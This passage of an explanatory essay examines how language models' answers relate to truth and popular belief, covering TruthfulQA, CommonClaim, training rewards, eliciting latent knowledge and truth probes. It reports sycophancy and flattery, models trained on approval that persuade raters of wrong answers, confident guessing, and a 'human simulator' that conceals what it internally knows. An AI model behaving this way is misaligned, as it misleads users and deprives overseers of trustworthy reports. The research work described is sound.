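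The surprisingly popular method needs respondents to predict what share of people will agree, but respondents to Nguyen and colleagues' survey predicted only whether most people would. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 86 percent agreed and 95 percent predicted that most others would. This does not make disagreement surprisingly popular, because the 95 percent is the share of respondents who expected a majority to agree, not the size of the majority they expected.

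The method grew out of Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum, which, as *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) explains, he proposed in 2004 to encourage honest answers. It rewards accurate predictions and also gives each answer a score:

answer score = log(actual share / predicted share)

In the Philadelphia example, with natural logarithms, "no" scores about log(0.35 / 0.25), or 0.34, and "yes" scores about log(0.65 / 0.75), or −0.14. In theory, people maximize their expected score by reporting what they really think. A tester can therefore use the serum for opinions, where there is no fact to check, though a high score does not make an opinion true.

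### Asking models about other models

The surprisingly popular method fails if a panel has no informed minority that expects to lose the vote, and panels of language models may not have one. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) asked five open models for an answer, a confidence level and a prediction of how the votes would split. It collected 125 answers per question and compared five ways of combining them, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular method. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer across four benchmarks, one of which tests common sense. On a small set of expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 percent of the time.

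The models predicted one another's answers better than they identified the truth. To test this similarity further, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs still agreed more often than chance, by up to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Shared knowledge cannot explain this agreement, since the questions had no right answer. The five models came from only three families, so a more varied panel might contain the informed minority that this one lacked.

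In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) observe over many questions how one model's answers correlate with another's, instead of asking models to predict each other's answers. They prove that, under their assumptions, the surprisingly popular rule does not beat majority voting on average. They suggest that the rule corrects a bias in human crowds that is weaker in models.

They then propose a modified rule and a way of weighting votes. On a two-option question, a model's ideal weight is

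weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A model that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so one model of the first kind would outvote five of the second. A tester can estimate these accuracies without an answer key by using patterns of agreement, as in cultural consensus theory. Ai and colleagues' methods consistently beat majority voting in their tests, which included exam questions and data from a maternal health programme. Kohli had less success with other weighting methods, which closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the nine models and an independent panel, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

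### Popular misconceptions

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to test models on questions where common belief is often wrong. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and according to *HalluLens* (2025), most of them concern misconceptions. A model that has learned to imitate human writing may repeat these misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. The benchmark therefore also scores whether answers are informative.

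The best model in 2021 gave truthful answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family, but they did better on ordinary trivia questions in a similar format, which suggests that they had learned the popular errors along with the facts.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated this pattern. According to *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), the test's makers tried many questions on a version of GPT-3 and discarded those it answered correctly. They then wrote more questions inspired by the remaining ones, but did not filter these. GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered part. Questions selected because one large model got them wrong will tend to be hard for similar models.

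OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before training on human feedback, and much better afterwards. GPT-4's additional knowledge had apparently helped little until training also rewarded accurate answers over familiar ones.

TruthfulQA's answer key also has many problems. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) checked every question against sources such as government agencies and updated 238 entries, or 29 percent, because correct answers were missing or out of date. For example, one question asks for cities that get more rain than Seattle, and a model can easily name a correct city that is not in the answer key.

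According to *DISCO* (2025), the 2025 revision of TruthfulQA removed outdated questions, leaving 791, and added a format in which the model chooses between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. This format avoids the problem of incomplete lists of answers. One question asks which company makes the objectively best razor. The correct answer is that there is no objectively correct answer, so "Gillette" is wrong however many people would say it.

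TruthfulQA does not record how many people believe each misconception. Most people may believe some of them, while others may be well known but believed by few. A high score shows that a model avoids these misconceptions, but not how often this requires answers that contradict what most people believe.

### Labelling truth and common knowledge together

CommonClaim, a dataset that Stephen Casper and colleagues published in 2023, combines truth and common knowledge in a single label. People labelled each of its 20,000 GPT-3-generated statements as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither. Casper and colleagues wanted to find prompts that make a model state obvious falsehoods, so it was useful to set obscure claims aside.

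The label works less well when common belief and truth come apart. The table shows how a well-informed person would presumably label four statements.

| Statement | True? | Do most people accept it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball is round | Yes | Yes | Commonly known to be true |
| A ball is square | No | No | Commonly known to be false |
| Baby rattlesnakes are more dangerous than adults | No | Yes, in the survey of nurses | Neither |
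| Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania | Yes | No, in Prelec and colleagues' surveys | Neither |

The choice of standard matters most for the last two statements, and they end up in the same group as obscure facts and matters of opinion. A labeller who believed the rattlesnake myth would probably label it commonly known to be true, which would put a false statement among the true ones. To separate these cases, a dataset needs one label for whether a statement is true, based on a reliable source, and another for how many people accept it, based on a survey.

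## What a model's answer expresses: a belief, a fact or an imitation

Separate labels for truth and popularity would show that a model is right to reject the rattlesnake myth and that most of the nurses disagree with the model, but not why it answered "no". The model may have used what it learned about snakes, repeated what people usually write in reply to such questions, or given the kind of answer that human raters rewarded during training. The reason hardly matters for a single well-known myth, but it matters more when people rely on a model for something they cannot check.

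### What each stage of training rewards

Companies first train a model to predict text. For each token in a passage, the model incurs a penalty:

penalty = −log P(actual next token)

Suppose 73 of every 100 similar texts go on to say that baby rattlesnakes are more dangerous than adults. The model's average penalty is lowest when it gives that continuation a probability of 0.73, whether or not the statement is true. A text that begins "As a herpetologist, I" tends to continue differently, so the model learns to write like many speakers. It also learns many facts, because most of what people write about everyday matters is true. TruthfulQA tests for the errors it learns along with those facts.

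Prediction can also produce statements that nobody believes. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Text prediction teaches a model what birthdays look like, but little about a particular birthday that rarely appears in the training text. The paper estimates that if a fifth of birthdays appear there only once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

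In a later stage, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The company then trains the chatbot to write replies with high scores. If most raters believe the rattlesnake myth and don't look it up, replies that confirm it will score higher. In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used approval to train models on a reading task and a programming task, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. People approved of more answers after this training, but the models weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

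This stage can also make a model sycophantic, so that it agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its answers less accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in 11 models in 2025 and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants also rated sycophantic replies as better, so a company that trains on such ratings will reward sycophancy. In another 2025 study, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58 percent of cases, to a correct answer in 44 percent and to a wrong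 one in 15 percent. Only the changes to a wrong answer are clearly faults, because it is reasonable to drop a mistake when challenged.

Developers also train many recent models on problems with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that such training raised one model's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school students from 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent. A program compared the model's final answers with the correct ones, so the training did not depend on human approval.

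Right-or-wrong grading has a side effect, however. A guess with a 25 percent chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. *Why language models hallucinate* suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, a mistake costs three points, and a guess with a 25 percent chance of being right loses two points on average:

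0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2

Training on checkable problems does not stop models from going along with users either. In 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered competition problems to make the theorems false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still offered a "proof" 29 percent of the time. It may have learned to take the premise for granted, rather than to please users, because exercises nearly always ask for proofs of true theorems.

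### The reporter and the simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to report what it knows when its trainers may be mistaken. In their example, a model guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the vault's camera will show, and people use the predictions to choose what the vault's machinery should do. To predict the video, the model has to work out what happens in the room. If a thief swaps the diamond for a photograph held up to the camera, the model may represent the theft internally, and in that sense know that the diamond is gone, even though the video looks normal.

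Suppose the trainers teach the model to answer questions about the vault by rewarding answers that match those of a human judge who has watched the video. The model could learn to report what it has worked out about the room, which Christiano and colleagues call direct translation, or it could become a human simulator and say what the judge would conclude from the video.

| What happened | Judge's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
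|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and left a photograph | Safe | Gone | Safe |

If the judge is wrong about 20 of 1,000 training questions, a perfect direct translator matches the judge on 980 and a perfect simulator on all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the trainers used only questions the judge is sure to get right, both would match the judge on every question, and their answers would not distinguish them.

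The same problem affects tests of common sense. Someone who knows that the rattlesnake myth is false can catch a model that simulates the nurses, but not one that simulates a herpetologist. Every misconception in TruthfulQA has a published correction, so a model could do well by saying what informed people accept. Its answers would differ from those of a model that states the truth only where informed people are wrong, and there the answer key would probably be wrong too.

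Asking a model both "Is it true?" and "Would most people agree?" only partly shows what its answers express. If it answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second about the rattlesnakes, it does not equate truth with popular opinion. But its "no" could still be a prediction of what a better-informed judge would say.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a possible remedy, which is to reward answers that vary more with the model's internal state. This would favor a direct translator, whose answer depends on what happened in the vault, over a human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a simulator could use the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video, and its answers would then vary without becoming more truthful.

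### When a user believes something false

Models sometimes confuse what a user believes with what is true, even when the user states the belief outright. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks "Do I believe that?" about the same claim. The right answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true. GPT-4o got 98.2 percent right when the claim was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

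Ignorance does not explain these results, because the newest models were more than 90 percent reliable at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's summary of the study. The newer models were also right 95 percent of the time when the false belief belonged to someone else, compared with 62.6 percent when it belonged to the user. That is encouraging for the prediction standard, because "Would most people agree?" is also a question about other people. But it is a harder question, because the tester doesn't tell the model what those people believe.

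In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the task with ten open models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

This pattern makes sense if the models were checking the claim instead of answering the question. A model that finds a claim false will tend to tell a user "no, you don't believe that" and "yes, you doubt that". Nguyen and Salim had another model sort samples of the written reasoning and found explicit fact-checking in 42.9 percent of them. On false claims, the answers with fact-checking were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest. The researchers then told the models either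 to check the facts or not to, and the table shows the resulting accuracy on false claims.

| How the user's statement begins | No added instruction | Told to fact-check | Told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "I think", "I suppose" or "I am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

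The models can therefore often acknowledge a false belief but tend to answer a different question. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because "yes" is always the right answer and the instruction may simply have made the models say it more often. Nguyen and Salim addressed this objection in a separate experiment by reducing the weight that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave to the words of the claim when answering. Its accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 percent, while its ability to recognise the same kind of claims as false fell only from 83 to 80 percent. The method did little or nothing for the other nine models. None of the ten was a leading commercial model, which may behave differently.

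The same confusion could affect surveys of common sense. The models in the largest survey gave the same answer to "Do you agree?" and "Would most people agree?" about 90 percent of the time. If some of them answered both questions by judging whether the statement was true, their awareness scores partly measure knowledge of the world instead of knowledge of what people believe.

### Reading a model's internal activity

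If answers alone cannot separate a reporter from a simulator, researchers can look at what happens inside the model. As a model reads a statement, it computes long lists of numbers at each step. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists, h, and estimates whether the statement is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit statements that people have labelled true or false. If the probe then works on new statements, the model's internal activity contains information that correlates with truth. But people supplied the labels, and most true statements are also widely accepted, so the probe could have learned to detect what people accept.

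In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without labels. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looked for a probe whose two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, made this quantity small:

loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite claims. The second term favors probabilities close to 0 or 1. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

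Consistency is not enough to pick out the truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. In one experiment, they added a line to film reviews saying, at random, either that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The probe was supposed to detect whether the review was positive, but it often learned to detect Alice's opinion instead. In that case, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0 whenever Alice says "positive", and the loss is zero. Such a probe detects a stated belief, so it would mislead anyone who used it to detect truth.

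Probes trained with labels have also had problems. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in 2023 that some failed on statements containing "not" after training on statements without it. A year later, Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced this failure to a pattern in the models' activity that reverses when a statement is negated. They separated that pattern from a more general one to build a classifier that told true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy. The earlier failures therefore do not show that models lack a general representation of truth. However, the classifier could still be detecting a representation of what informed people accept, because this would agree with the truth on nearly all of the test statements.

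A 2023 experiment by Alex Mallen and colleagues comes closer to the case of the vault. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". Probes trained only on Alice's questions could often recover the right answers to Bob's. True statements ranked above false ones less reliably in Bob's context than in Alice's, and the probes closed 89 percent of that gap. So a model can give a wrong answer while information about the right one remains available inside it. But the researchers had trained the models to make these mistakes and knew the right answers. A probe may work less well when a model has learned its mistakes from millions of people.

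Other researchers have looked for representations of what somebody else believes. In a typical story, a barista, Noor, fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. Wentao Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes could read from a model's activity both what was in the jug and what Noor thought was in it. When they altered that activity, the model's answers about characters' beliefs changed, which suggests that the model used the information. Also in 2024, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that such representations were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, even when the new wording should have made the task easier.

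A reader can work out what Noor believes from these stories alone, but can't work out what 75 nurses in Southern California think from the statement about rattlesnakes. A more relevant experiment would train one probe on plain facts and another on survey results, then apply both to popular misconceptions. If the first probe classified a misconception as false and the second predicted that most people believe it, the model would at least represent truth and popularity separately.

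### What developers want an answer to express

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, version online in May 2026) says that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. Its confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with "the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It should also disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and avoid vague answers meant to placate people. A model that met this description would reject the rattlesnake myth however many nurses accepted it, and even if a health agency repeated it, provided the evidence was good enough.

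Askell and Carlsmith apply these rules only to sincere assertions. A model that plays a role, or writes a persuasive essay on request, is not lying when the text differs from its own views. It can also explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the context makes the framework clear. By the same reasoning, "Yes, most people would agree" can be an honest answer about a myth. An answer is harder to classify when a tester tells the model to act as a survey participant, as in one of the prompt checks on GPT-4o. If the model treats this as a role, its "I agree" is weak evidence of its own view.

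OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company criticises models that optimise for "immediate approval", which fairly describes sycophancy. It also doesn't want a model to decide privately what someone "really" wants and act on it.

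For contested questions, an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asked the model to give each view attention in proportion to both the evidence for it and how widely people hold it. Under this rule, a view's popularity can justify mentioning it but does not make it more credible. A chatbot could mention that many people fear baby rattlesnakes more than adult ones and then say that these people are mistaken.

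Under its constitution, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, and several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". It may also keep its opinions to itself without being dishonest. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained models to have traits that include avoiding strong partisan stances.

These documents describe aims, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to them. But where training achieves those aims, it affects what a survey can measure. If asked whether "Abolish the police is an extreme stance taken by democrats", a model that follows Anthropic's guidance would set out the main views and decline to take a side. A survey that accepts only "yes" or "no" forces the model to choose, and the tester then records the slightly more probable word as the model's opinion.
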